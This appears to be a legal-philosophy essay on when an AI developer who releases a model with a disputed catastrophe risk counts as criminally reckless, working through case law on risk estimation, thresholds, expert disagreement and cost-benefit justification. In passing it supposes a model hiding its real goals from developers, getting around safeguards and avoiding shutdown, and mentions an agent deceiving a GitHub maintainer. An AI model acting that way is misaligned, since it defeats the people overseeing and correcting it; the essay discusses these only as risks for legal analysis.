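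Somebody must still estimate the risk. Robinson defines a prohibited risk as a risk of harm so likely and so serious that a reasonable person would not judge the risk justified. To argue that such risks are real, he imagines a thousand drivers passing a school playground at 50 miles per hour and a thousand passing it at 30. We can expect the faster group to injure more children. Nobody can estimate the risk of building superintelligence this way, because we can't watch a thousand companies build it and count the catastrophes.

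### What the defendant knew

Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, proposes measuring the risk by what the defendant knew rather than what she believed. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and justified, so the calculation excludes mistaken beliefs, along with any facts the defendant had not learned. The professor's belief that the fighting threatened Tel Aviv was false, so a court applying this test would ignore it when calculating the danger to his children.

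Johnson finds this method in the Model Penal Code, under which jurors consider "the circumstances known to" the defendant. He traces the phrase to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who used it as a Massachusetts judge in *Commonwealth v. Pierce* (1884). A doctor had kept a patient in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days, and she died. Holmes upheld the doctor's manslaughter conviction. The court measured the danger by common experience, given what the doctor knew about the treatment, so his own "expectation of good results" did not matter.

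Holmes stopped there, but as Johnson reads the Code, its drafters used the formula only to decide whether the conduct was wrongful and treated the defendant's blameworthiness as a separate question. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Gordon was aware of the risk, and Gordon was not.

Stark describes the proposal slightly differently, as ignoring those of the defendant's beliefs that are provably false. The difference is trivial in Parker's case, since anyone can find out whether the neighbours were home, but it could decide a case about a disputed risk. Suppose Hilda's 20% rests on the claim that a much more capable model would hide its real goals from its developers. Nobody can prove that claim false, so it still counts on Stark's description. Johnson's formula excludes it, along with Gordon's claim that such a model would stay under control, because nobody knows either claim to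 be true.

That leaves a list of test results that both sides accept, to be judged by common experience, but nobody has much experience with frontier AI. Holmes's method works for kerosene because people already knew what it does to skin. Stark once accepted Johnson's proposal but now thinks it may be impractical wherever the truth of a belief is unclear.

### What the evidence supports

On the evidence-centred view, the risk is what a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence the defendant had. Stark takes his version from the philosopher John Oberdiek, who uses the gravest probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

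Alexander and Ferzan passed too quickly over the option of judging a risk by the evidence for it. Lawford-Smith, following the philosopher Hugh Mellor, distinguishes three things people call probability. Physical probability is a feature of the world, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a certain period. Credence is how confident a particular person is. Epistemic probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone feels about it. Alexander and Ferzan rejected the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer and moved straight to credence. But epistemic probability also allows for missing information, and unlike credence, it doesn't change when a defendant becomes more optimistic.

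Simons gives a similar reply to the bowling ball example. The court can use the risk estimate of a reasonable person in the position of the man with the ball, without having to choose between the doorman's estimate and the window washer's. This reasonable person starts from the man's actual beliefs but perceives and reasons as well as the community fairly expects.

That answer works well for bowling balls but is less complete for Hilda and Gordon, because some apparently reasonable people who have read the file agree with her, while others are much closer to his view. Under the evidence-centred view, the court must ask what the evidence supports, which is what the experts dispute.

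If a court takes Oberdiek's word "gravest" literally, the word could settle whose estimate counts. When reasonable estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, the gravest is 20%, so the most worried of the reasonable people decide how large the risk was. That might be a sensible rule for catastrophes, but a court would need a better reason than Oberdiek's wording to convict someone under it.

### Stark's compromise

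Stark combines the two approaches. A defendant is reckless only if she believes that her conduct carries the risk, her belief is reasonable, and she goes ahead in a way that shows insufficient concern for others.

Parker meets this test. Any reasonable person who sets fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house would think that the neighbours might be home, so it was only luck that nobody was in danger. Stark imagines a twin, Barker, who does the same thing with the same beliefs when the neighbours are home. He thinks convicting Barker and acquitting Parker would give luck too much weight. Stark finds the professor's case harder than Robinson does. If someone with the professor's knowledge could reasonably have feared that the violence would spread to Tel Aviv, there is good reason to punish the professor.

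Stark makes an exception for people who overestimate a risk that was already too high. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, believing that the playground is full and that she may well kill a child, when the children are obviously in class. Her estimate is unreasonable, but she is still reckless about the smaller risk that a reasonable driver would have seen, if that risk was also unjustified. Likewise, if the evidence supported only a 2% chance of catastrophe, and 2% was still too much, Hilda couldn't avoid a finding of recklessness by showing that her own estimate was too high.

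Stark makes no matching exception for people who underestimate a risk. He says they cannot be reckless, however unreasonable they were, though they may be negligent. His test never makes anyone reckless whom Alexander and Ferzan would acquit. He regards this as an advantage because "reasonable" is vague, and vagueness is more troubling when it leads to a conviction than to an acquittal.

The table applies each view to the two developers. The answer depends on what the evidence really supported, and we assume here that we know this.

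| Whose estimate counts | Who is reckless if the evidence supported about 20% | Who is reckless if the evidence supported a negligible risk |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's (Alexander and Ferzan) | Hilda | Hilda |
| One based on what the defendant knew, if the defendant must also be aware of the risk (Johnson's reading of the Model Penal Code) | Hilda | Neither |
| A reasonable person's, if the defendant need not be aware of the risk | Hilda and Gordon | Neither |
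| The defendant's, provided it was reasonable (Stark) | Hilda | Neither |

Johnson's and Stark's views would protect Hilda from conviction for an imaginary danger, but they would not make Gordon reckless, even if the danger was real and he should have seen it. He is reckless only if the law drops the requirement that he be aware of the risk, as American tort law sometimes does and English criminal law did between *Caldwell* and *R v G*.

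### Is Gordon indifferent?

One way to hold Gordon culpable is to look at how much he cares about others. Simons argues that a defendant's beliefs are an incomplete guide to blame, and that the law should also consider culpable indifference, a lack of proper concern for the rights and interests of others. In his example, one manufacturer studies the safety of a product thoroughly and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh the risks. Another wants to rush the product to market and never looks into its safety. Simons thinks the second manufacturer is worse, although it knows less.

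The philosopher Antony Duff goes further and would count some people who never noticed a risk as reckless. Greenberg quotes two versions of Duff's test. In the earlier one, a reckless person shows "gross indifference" to the particular risk or to the interests it threatens. In the later one, the person accepts the risk as worth taking for the sake of what he is doing. Duff thinks a man who attacks someone violently can meet this test without considering that his victim might die, because the danger is so closely connected to the attack that his failure to notice it shows how little the victim's life matters to him.

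Greenberg objects that nobody can accept a risk he is unaware of. Suppose you tell your friends an embarrassing story about your partner and fail to notice her discomfort. This may show that you don't care enough about her feelings in general, but you have not decided that telling the story was worth this particular discomfort. Greenberg seems right about what it means to accept something. A legislature could still punish extreme indifference as severely as recklessness, but it should make clear that it is punishing a different fault.

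Whether Gordon is indifferent depends on how he came to be so confident. If he set a release date and never opened the file, he resembles the manufacturer who rushed. If he spent a year on the question, paid critics to attack his reasoning and still concluded that the danger was imaginary, it is very hard to say that he didn't care, even if he was wrong.

The difficult case lies in between. Suppose Gordon read the file, and prosecutors later find an email in which he says that he would have released the model even at a 20% risk. The email is damning evidence about his character, but Simons insists that criminal law should punish attitudes only where they influence what someone does. If a reckless driver hoped his victim would die, but the hope made no difference to how he drove, Simons would not add to his sentence for it. Gordon's email should count against him if his lack of concern explains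 why he found the sceptics so persuasive. If he would have reached the same view anyway, the email shows only what he would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### Is Gordon too confident?

Another fix is to hold people liable for confidence that no reasonable person would have. Simons adapts an example from Alexander and Ferzan about Sam and Ruth, a socially ambitious couple who leave their small child in a bath with the water running and go downstairs to greet their dinner guests. In Simons's version, they remember the child but assure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream, and they sincerely believe there is no danger. Simons calls their inference grossly unreasonable, supposes that it comes from selfish concern with their social standing, and sees no good reason why it should protect them from blame.

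This is close to how Holmes treated the doctor with the kerosene. If people can be reckless for drawing a bad conclusion, recklessness and negligence differ only in degree, as Simons accepts. A jury would then have to decide whether the conclusion was unreasonable enough to justify prison, using the kind of vague standard that Stark would rather keep for acquittals. This is tolerable for Sam and Ruth because no competent adult shares their view of baths, but it is harder to accept for Gordon, who can call expert witnesses to support his view.

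A less drastic approach is to ask whether Gordon thinks the risk is nil. In discussing crimes that depend on a victim's age, Johnson observes that even someone with a reasonable belief can be aware of a high chance, such as 40%, that it is mistaken. A man may believe that someone is over eighteen and still know that he could easily be wrong, and a developer may likewise believe that his model is safe without believing that the risk is zero.

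Suppose Gordon concedes, when pressed, a 5% chance that the worried experts are right, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Multiplying the two gives him a risk of 1%, even if he assumes there is no danger when those experts are wrong. He could put the risk at zero only if he were certain they were mistaken, and few people with his file could honestly claim that. If he admits to 1%, he is aware of a risk even on the belief-centred view, though that doesn't settle whether 1% is enough to make him reckless.

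This argument doesn't apply to a developer like Gordon, who is truly certain. But it does mean that probably fewer people are truly certain than would find it convenient to be.

### Choosing between experts

Gordon's best defence is that respectable experts agreed with him. English courts have long dealt with this defence in medical negligence cases, where doctors often disagree about treatment.

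In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with very little physical restraint. The convulsions fractured his hip sockets. Some doctors routinely used relaxants, while others thought the drugs added a danger of their own. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if another body disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

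In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added the condition that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion that stands up to logical analysis. A judge need not accept their opinion merely because they are distinguished and sincere. The case concerned a two-year-old boy in hospital who had trouble breathing. The doctor responsible failed to come, his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. A tube in his airway would have saved him, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. Experts disagreed about whether leaving it out would have been acceptable. The Lords accepted the experts who supported the doctor, and they expected judges to reject such opinions only rarely.

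These cases are about negligence, but a court could borrow their approach to decide whether an estimate of risk was reasonable. If both camps include responsible experts, it is reasonable to believe either camp. Gordon's and Hilda's estimates would then both be reasonable, so Gordon would not even be negligent, while Hilda would be reckless under Stark's test. Awkwardly, a rule that judges devised to protect professionals who disagree would protect Gordon but help convict Hilda.

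A court could avoid this by applying *Bolam* to conduct, as the original judge did. The question in that case was whether responsible doctors accepted the practice, not whether this doctor had private doubts. If responsible experts would approve releasing the model, both developers behaved acceptably, whatever Hilda feared. But then the fact that other people were less worried would excuse someone who went ahead believing there was a one in five chance of catastrophe. This approach also fits badly with *SuperValu*, where the US Supreme Court refused to let companies rely on a respectable interpretation that they did not themselves believe.

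*Bolitho* is more useful against Gordon. A court would have to look at what his experts think, and most sceptics do not say the risk is nil. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, call the risk of an AI takeover speculative, not zero. Their view supports a developer who says the danger is unproven, but not one who says it doesn't exist.

The optimistic experts also assume that engineers will use ordinary safeguards. If Gordon has used them, he can fairly rely on the experts' opinion. But he can't if he has given his model a bank account and unrestricted access to the internet, just as a doctor can't cite experts who favour a drug to justify giving ten times the dose.

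## How large must a risk be when nobody can put a reliable number on it?

If Gordon, the optimistic developer, admits to a 1% chance that releasing his model will cause a catastrophe, whether he is reckless depends partly on whether 1% is "substantial". Neither the Model Penal Code nor the Australian Criminal Code gives a number. The lack of a number usually makes little difference when someone fires a gun into a crowd, because the risk exceeds any plausible threshold, but it matters a great deal when one expert puts the risk at one in ten and another puts it at one in ten thousand.

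### Is there a minimum probability?

Simons sets out two ways to read the Model Penal Code. On one reading, a risk is "substantial" only if it reaches a fixed minimum probability, say 5%, whatever the harm. To be reckless, someone who throws a punch must be aware of at least a 5% chance of injuring the victim, and a shopkeeper who sells whisky to a teenager must be aware of at least a 5% chance that the buyer is under age. Gordon would not be reckless at a 1% risk, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth.

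On the other reading, the threshold varies. It may fall as the harm gets worse, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial but a 1% risk of a broken arm is not. It may also fall as the reason for taking the risk gets weaker. A man who shoots into the air to frighten his neighbour probably won't kill anyone, but the risk may still be substantial because he has no good reason to take it. The Code's drafters mostly treated the threshold as separate from the justification, but they conceded in a footnote that "less substantial risks might suffice" if nobody could pretend to justify them.

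In *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a fatal skiing collision, Colorado's Supreme Court said that how likely a harm must be to count as a substantial risk depends on how serious it is. In a passage that Simons quotes, the court gives the example of someone who points a revolver with one bullet in it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial even though the odds are no better than one in six. By contrast, a fairly high chance of a very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

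This seems the better reading, at least for large harms. A fixed 5% minimum would require a justification for a 6% chance of bruising someone but not for a 4% chance of destroying a city.

Alexander and Ferzan would drop the requirement that a risk be "substantial." Alexander's example, as Simons reports it, is a Russian roulette machine with an extremely low chance of killing. Suppose it has a million chambers and one bullet, and a man straps a stranger into it for fun. Under almost any fixed minimum, he would be acquitted. Alexander would call him reckless, because he had no reason to expose the stranger to even that much danger. But a surgeon may be justified in running a very large risk. If the reasons for running a risk settle both cases, the law doesn't need a separate requirement that the risk be substantial.

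Stark would keep a minimum level of risk because he thinks a legislature should have to show that a risk reached a problematic level before making citizens answer in public for taking it. Otherwise a prosecutor could ask anyone to justify lighting candles on a birthday cake. But Stark accepts that the level can vary with what is at stake, so he could set it much lower for deaths than for broken windows.

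### Must the defendant think the risk is substantial?

According to Simons, the Code's official commentary makes it fairly clear that the defendant must be aware that the risk is substantial, but needn't be aware that it is unjustifiable. The defendant doesn't have to think of the word "substantial". A speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and says "I think I can probably avoid him, but anyway, it's worth the risk" knows enough. Likewise, if Gordon correctly puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and the law treats that chance as substantial, he knows enough even if he calls it negligible.

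The harder case is someone who knows there is some risk but sincerely thinks it is tiny. Simons finds that American courts have ruled differently in such cases. In *People v. Strong* (1975), a man believed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab the person without doing harm. He put three knives and a hatchet into someone's chest, and the victim died. New York's highest court ruled that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because it could have found that he had not perceived the danger. An Arizona court was similarly lenient with a youth who thought he was skilled enough to ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park. But a Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict after a contest to see whether one person could flip open a knife before the other drew a loaded gun. The court seems to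 have considered it irrelevant whether the defendant thought the danger was minimal.

Australia's federal Criminal Code is stricter on people who underestimate a risk. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* points out that a person can be reckless under the Code despite having thought the risk minor, because the size of the risk is judged from the standpoint of a reasonable observer.

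Suppose Gordon admits he thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, and the court finds that a reasonable observer would have put it at one in a hundred. He would have a decent defence in New York and a poor one under Australian federal law. If he honestly thought there was no risk at all, he would have a defence in both.

### Probable or merely possible?

A jury in Victoria acquitted a man accused of recklessly causing serious injury by kicking someone in the head. Prosecutors then tried to lower the state's test for recklessness from foreseeing that harm was probable to foreseeing that it was possible, as in New South Wales. The High Court of Australia rejected their argument by four votes to three in *Director of Public Prosecutions Reference No 1 of 2019* (2021).

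The majority kept the probability test without holding that it was better. Three of the four judges kept it because Parliament had raised the penalty for the offence, and created related offences, on the understanding that this was the test. The fourth, Justice James Edelman, thought the possibility test more principled and voted to keep the probability test "not without considerable hesitation".

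Edelman argued that the two tests are closer than they sound, because the possibility test also requires that running the risk was unreasonable, and this is less likely when the harm is less likely. But he gave an example where the choice of test would matter. A driver speeds along a quiet country road at midnight without headlights and hits a pedestrian. The driver had no reason to think anyone was likely to be there, so he might well be acquitted in Victoria. He would be much more likely to be convicted under the possibility test, because he surely knew someone could be there and his driving was plainly unreasonable.

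On most estimates, an AI catastrophe, like that pedestrian, is possible but not probable. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Victorian courts once required a harm to be more likely than not to count as probable, but gave this up in a case of Russian roulette. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites a High Court decision that treated a "likely" result as one with a "real and not remote" chance of happening. A one in six chance can therefore be probable, but it would be a stretch to call a 1% chance probable, and nobody would say it of 0.01%.

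The Victorian Law Reform Commission reviewed Victoria's test for recklessness and recommended in 2024 that the state keep it. The Commission's *Executive summary* describes a possibility test as too broad on its own. Adding a reasonableness requirement would narrow it but also make it more complex and shift attention away from what the accused was thinking. The Commission also feared that a lower threshold would lead to more serious charges, particularly against First Peoples and young people.

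These are good reasons for caution about offences such as assault, but they hardly apply to a company that runs a small risk of enormous harm. A probability test would exempt such a company almost completely.

### One accident and five estimates

Suppose an accident at an AI laboratory would kill one million people, and five qualified experts put the chance of it at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Multiplying each estimate by one million gives the expected deaths, meaning the average number of deaths if the laboratory took the same risk many times. They range from 100 to 100,000.

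| Estimate the court uses | Chance of the accident | Expected deaths | Substantial if the minimum is 1%? | Substantial if the minimum is 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01% | 100 | No | No |
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 | No | No |
| Mean | 2.2% | About 22,400 | Yes | No |
| Gravest | 10% | 100,000 | Yes | Yes |

With a fixed minimum, the choice of estimate can decide the case. If the court uses the lowest estimate, the laboratory needs only one credible expert who puts the risk below the minimum. If it uses the mean, the result depends mostly on the most worried expert, whose estimate makes up almost nine-tenths of the total. Without her estimate, the mean falls from 2.2% to 0.3%. Responses to the 2023 survey of AI researchers were skewed in the same way, with a mean more than three times the median.

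The median is steadier, at 0.1% with or without her estimate. But it would also stay at 0.1% if she had said 90% instead of 10%, which is a serious flaw when a million lives are at stake. Some forecasters use the geometric mean, here the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together, because it keeps one high figure from dominating the result. That gives about 0.25%, but a single estimate of exactly zero would reduce it to zero.

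Judges have dealt with ranges before. The 2016 appeal judgment in the manslaughter case against the doctor Hadiza Bawa-Garba gives a boy's risk of dying from his illness as between 4% and 20.8% when he was admitted to hospital. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, and doctors can try to narrow it by studying similar patients. The range in our example is much wider, with a top a thousand times the bottom, and we have no similar accidents to study.

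The choice of estimate matters much less if the threshold depends on how many people would die. The risk in the Colorado court's revolver example amounts to one-sixth of an expected death. The most optimistic expert's estimate implies 100 expected deaths, or 600 times as many. If the revolver's risk is substantial, it is hard to see why the laboratory's isn't. On this approach, all five experts have described a substantial risk despite their disagreement, and the remaining question is whether anything justifies it.

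Expected deaths are a reasonable guide to whether a risk needs a justification, but a poor guide to how guilty someone is for taking it without one. If the million people are the residents of one city, each of them faces a 0.01% risk on the lowest estimate, about 1,700 times smaller than the risk to the person in front of the revolver. A 0.01% chance of killing a million people also has the same expected deaths as the certainty of killing a hundred, but someone who is certain of killing a hundred people acts knowingly, which is much worse.

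### What would each rule do to ordinary research?

Suppose a university group plans a routine experiment on a small model. Most reasonable experts would call it harmless, but 5% of reasonable experts would see at least a 1% chance that it leads to an accident on the same scale. If the group consults two experts at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gives an estimate that high. If it consults twenty, the chance is about 64%. A court that always used the highest reasonable estimate would therefore find a substantial risk in almost any project that enough people had reviewed.

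Relying on the lowest estimate would permit too much, because a company that asks enough people will eventually find someone who thinks its most dangerous project is fine.

Averaging the reviewers' estimates is fairer, but on expected deaths alone, the university's routine experiment still looks worse than the revolver. If nineteen reviewers put the risk at zero and one puts it at 1%, the mean is 0.05%, which implies 500 expected deaths when the harm is a million deaths.

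Oberdiek's version of the evidence-centred view, which uses the gravest *reasonable* estimate, could solve this problem if courts take the word "reasonable" seriously. The court should ask the worried reviewer how the experiment could lead to a disaster. If she can point to a step that the other nineteen overlooked, she may deserve more weight than all of them together. The court should ignore her number if she can say only that nobody can rule out a disaster.

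### Risks with several steps

Parker's 5% risk of killing his neighbours came from multiplying two chances, and each further uncertain step would lower it. If the fire had a 50% chance of getting through the shared wall, and Stark's numbers did not already include that chance, the risk would be 2.5%.

Many imagined AI disasters also require several things to go wrong. Suppose a model must acquire a dangerous goal, get around its safeguards, and then avoid being shut down for long enough to do the damage. An expert who gives each step about a 46% chance puts the risk of disaster at about 10%, while one who gives each step about a 4.6% chance puts it at about 0.01%. A tenfold difference on each step becomes a thousandfold difference in the result. Experts can therefore disagree as widely as the five in our example even if all of them are reasonable.

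Defence lawyers could make a disaster look unlikely by dividing it into ten steps and inviting the jury to give each one an even chance, which produces a total of about 0.1%. Multiplying the chances is correct only if each figure assumes that all the previous steps have happened. A model capable of getting around its safeguards is probably also good at avoiding shutdown, so an even chance for avoiding shutdown may be far too low. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Twenty separate routes with a 0.1% chance each would add up to about 2%. Prosecutors could inflate the total by counting the same route several times under different names.

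Stark adds that a risk is easier to justify the further it is from the harm. Putting someone in danger is harder to excuse than creating a chance that the conditions for danger will arise. This helps most researchers, because a published discovery usually contributes to a disaster only if many other people later make bad decisions.

### Does the defendant have to foresee how the harm will happen?

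In 1976, a chewing gum factory in New York used a powder called magnesium stearate to stop the gum from sticking to the machines. A heap of the powder will only smoulder or burn, but a dense enough cloud can explode. In February, the company's insurer warned that the dust in the air was dense enough to explode, and recommended an exhaust system and changes to the electrical equipment. Managers decided instead to modify the machines to run without the powder, and by November they had finished one. On the 21st, workers were sweeping and blowing dust off the pipes, in what was described in evidence as a "heavy fog", when an explosion and fire injured more than fifty people, six of whom died.

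In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals threw out an indictment of the company and four of its managers and staff for reckless manslaughter and negligent homicide after a fatal dust explosion. The judges accepted that there was evidence the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" of an explosion, and were willing to assume that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But nobody could prove what had ignited the dust. The prosecution's experts suggested a spark from a machine breaking apart, or liquid oxygen that had condensed on parts cooled with liquid nitrogen. The court found too little evidence that the defendants had foreseen, or should have foreseen, what triggered the explosion.

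Prosecutors replied that the defendants would be guilty whatever had ignited the dust, even lightning. The judges thought this would make the defendants criminally liable for any explosion, whatever its cause, until the dust was gone. They contrasted an earlier case, *People v. Kibbe*, in which robbers abandoned a helplessly drunk man beside an unlit road in freezing weather and a passing motorist killed him. The robbers could be guilty of his death even though he didn't freeze. The judges suggested that the result would have been different if an aeroplane making an emergency landing had hit him.

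The result depends on how narrowly we describe the trigger. Hardly anyone would have foreseen liquid oxygen dripping into powder. But if the trigger was a spark, the insurer nearly predicted it when it recommended changes to the electrical equipment. The court's approach seems too generous to the company, because removing the dust would have prevented the explosion whatever lit it.

New York judges have continued to argue about the rule. In *People v Roth*, a later explosion case, the dissent objected that the majority called the cause speculative even though a fire investigator was 99.9% certain it was a high-pressure washer.

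*Warner-Lambert* would be very useful to an AI developer. People who worry about loss of control often say that they can't predict how a system much more capable than they are would escape, only that it probably could. If a developer knew of that general danger and people died, its lawyers would argue that nobody had foreseen the particular way it happened. But the ruling concerns who caused a death, and an endangerment offence doesn't require a death. There may then be no trigger to foresee, and a prosecutor could rely on the general danger itself, which in *Warner-Lambert* was the explosive dust.

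### The optometrist who missed the signs

In an English case, the optometrist Honey Rose was not even aware of a general danger. Vincent Barker, aged seven, had a routine eye test with her in February 2012. Photographs taken that day showed a swollen optic nerve, and a specialist later said that any competent optometrist would have referred him to hospital urgently. Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later, Vincent died from a build-up of fluid in his brain that surgeons could have treated. The Court of Appeal recounts in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) that a jury convicted Rose of manslaughter by gross negligence.

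Her appeal depended on whether the jury could consider what she would have known if she had done her job properly. The summary *Rose v Regina* (2017) quotes the ruling that the court must judge the risk by what was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, without adding what a proper examination would have revealed. The "mere possibility that an assessment might reveal something life-threatening" is not an obvious risk of death. The judges quashed her conviction.

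The Association of Optometrists' *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017) quotes Sir Brian Leveson's concern that, under the alternative, professionals who negligently failed to do a routine eye or blood test could face manslaughter charges even though nothing had suggested that the patient might die.

Rose's case shows what English judges require for a homicide conviction when the defendant didn't see the danger. Because she was charged with gross negligence, the case doesn't establish how large a risk a reckless person must foresee. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* summarises a later decision in which the court said that a "serious" risk of death means something much more than minimal or remote. A 0.01% chance would probably fail that test unless the court gave extra weight to the number of potential victims.

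A developer who skipped a safety test could cite *Rose* and argue that the test might have revealed nothing. That argument would be good if, as with Vincent, there were few outward signs of trouble, but much weaker if earlier models had already behaved dangerously.

### Would speculative catastrophes make everything reckless?

Critics can object that nobody could do anything if a small chance of a terrible harm were enough for recklessness. Edelman quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who pointed out that avoiding all risk would mean giving up canned food, bathtubs, stairs and lifts.

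Requiring the risk to be unreasonable works well for everyday dangers. Edelman discusses a professional juggler who has performed for many years without an accident. He knows that he might misjudge a throw and hit a spectator, and one night he does. Even the prosecutors in the Victorian case agreed that he wouldn't be reckless. The chance of an accident was very remote, and it was reasonable for him to perform.

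This answer is less convincing when someone can make the stakes as large as they like. Suppose a critic says that a photo-editing app has a one in a billion chance of starting a chain of events that kills all eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths, or 48 times as many as the revolver. The developer can't prove that one in a billion is too high, and the critic could make the same claim about a vaccine.

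But someone else could say that *not* releasing the vaccine has a one in a billion chance of ending the world. If there is no evidence for either claim, a court has no reason to prefer one, and neither should affect its decision. A speculative catastrophe should count only if there is some evidence that the defendant's conduct makes it more likely than the alternatives would. Even the demanding view in *Howard's Criminal Law*, an Australian treatise that the Attorney-General's Department cites, requires more than a "bare logical possibility", and it sets the threshold that low only for conduct with no social value.

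There is more evidence for the fear of losing control of AI than for the story about the app. An agent's deception of a GitHub maintainer is poor evidence for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it is evidence that developers can't always rely on human checks.

A low minimum probability, such as one in a million, would be a further safeguard, because judges could dismiss the case against the app without hearing any argument about its benefits. But courts would also have to ignore a real one in a million chance of human extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A legislature might reasonably accept this, because no court could reliably distinguish one in a million from one in a billion without a record of past cases. The rule would not help the laboratory in our example, since even its most optimistic expert put the risk a hundred times higher than the minimum.

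## When is running a disputed risk unjustified?

Wechsler's surgeon can justifiably run a risk of death far above any threshold a court might set, because the patient has no safer chance. The same operation is probably unjustified if a pill would work just as well, or if the surgeon mainly wants to film a rare procedure for a conference. Likewise, a developer who admits to a 1% chance of catastrophe admits at most that the risk needs a justification, and may have a good one.

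### Who decides whether a risk was worth running?

The court decides whether a risk was unjustified, using the facts the defendant knew. Under a model instruction from New Jersey Courts, jurors who find that a defendant knew of and disregarded a risk of death must then decide whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, whatever the defendant thought.

Courts in some places would have little precedent to guide them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found no Australian case law on how to decide whether a defendant was justified in taking a risk. It expects courts to ask what an ordinary, reasonable person would consider justifiable.

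Limiting the court to facts known at the time can help either side. A surgeon who removes a healthy appendix for practice can't defend herself by pointing to a tumour she happened to find during the operation. Nor can a developer justify a rushed release by pointing to a drug that someone used the model to discover two years later. But a prosecutor can't argue that the developer should have used a safeguard that nobody had invented yet.

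The surgeon's risk is also easier to justify than an AI developer's because her patient agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it. Most of the people an AI disaster would kill never agreed to the risk. People may still impose some risks on strangers, as every driver does. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a test for negligence based on the Second Restatement of Torts, which compares the size of a risk with the social utility of the conduct "or the manner in which" the defendant did it. Driving to work is useful, but driving there at 100 miles per hour usually isn't worth the risk. Similarly, a developer may be justified in building a model but not in building it so fast.

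### How much is a three-month delay worth?

In tort, the Third Restatement's test for recklessness compares the burden of a precaution with the danger it would remove. Suppose a developer could delay a release by three months for more testing. The delay would cost the company and its customers $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $200 billion in damage. The table shows how much expected damage the delay would prevent, depending on whose estimate of the original risk is right.

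| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected damage the delay prevents | Compared with the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | One-hundredth |
| 0.1% | $100 million | One-tenth |
| 1% | $1 billion | Equal |
| 10% | $10 billion | Ten times |

If the risk is 10%, the delay is worth ten times what it costs, and refusing to wait looks much like indifference. At 1% the delay breaks even, and at 0.01% it costs a hundred times what it is worth. When the risk is a little above 1%, the developer is probably negligent but not reckless. At 2%, for instance, the delay is worth twice what it costs, but that margin seems too narrow to show the indifference that the Third Restatement requires.

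Experts may also disagree about how much the delay would help. If three months of testing removes only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even point rises from 1% to 10%. Someone who thinks research on controlling AI is hopeless could therefore put the risk at 5% and still think a short delay isn't worthwhile, though she would have a strong argument against building the model at all.

Much of this disagreement stops mattering when a precaution is cheap. If the potential loss is $200 billion, a $10 million safeguard that halves the risk breaks even when the probability of that loss is 0.01%, and is worth a thousand times its cost when the probability is 10%. A developer who knows about the risk and skips that safeguard can't justify the decision by citing the most optimistic expert.

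The calculation has to include everyone's losses, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk. The advanced programme prevents another $1 billion in expected damage for an extra $40 million. But it reduces the company's own expected losses by only $25 million, so a company that counts only those losses would choose the basic programme. That choice may make sense to shareholders, but their interests are a poor justification for endangering everyone else.

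### Do large benefits justify the risk?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can save lives on that scale, delay also leads to deaths. Suppose that waiting a year would lead to 10,000 deaths from disease but remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people. The expected deaths are then equal, and a court couldn't dismiss the developer's argument for going ahead as an excuse.

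But a benefit can justify a risk only if getting the benefit requires running the risk. A three-month delay would postpone most of the cures by three months, not prevent them. Amodei doesn't use them to defend going at full speed. He writes that "building it too fast is reckless" and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He was using "reckless" in its everyday sense, so he wasn't admitting to recklessness in the legal sense, but the statement would be awkward for a developer who shared his views and rushed anyway.

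Developers could also be tempted to take their estimates of danger and benefit from different experts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over partly because they expect it to change the world slowly. If they are right about the pace, AI probably won't cure most diseases within a decade either. A developer that relies on them for the danger and on Amodei for the benefits isn't weighing the two fairly.

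### Would a rival do it anyway?

Hilda and Gordon have identical models. Suppose the danger lies in the design, so the chance of catastrophe is 2% whether one of them releases the model or both do. Each will release even if the other holds back, so each can truthfully say that their own release adds no risk. If a court accepts both arguments, neither has to justify any of the 2% risk.

This argument can't be right as a general rule, since it would excuse everyone in any group large enough for each member to be replaceable. But a court can't ignore it completely, because what Hilda will do is one of the circumstances Gordon knows about.

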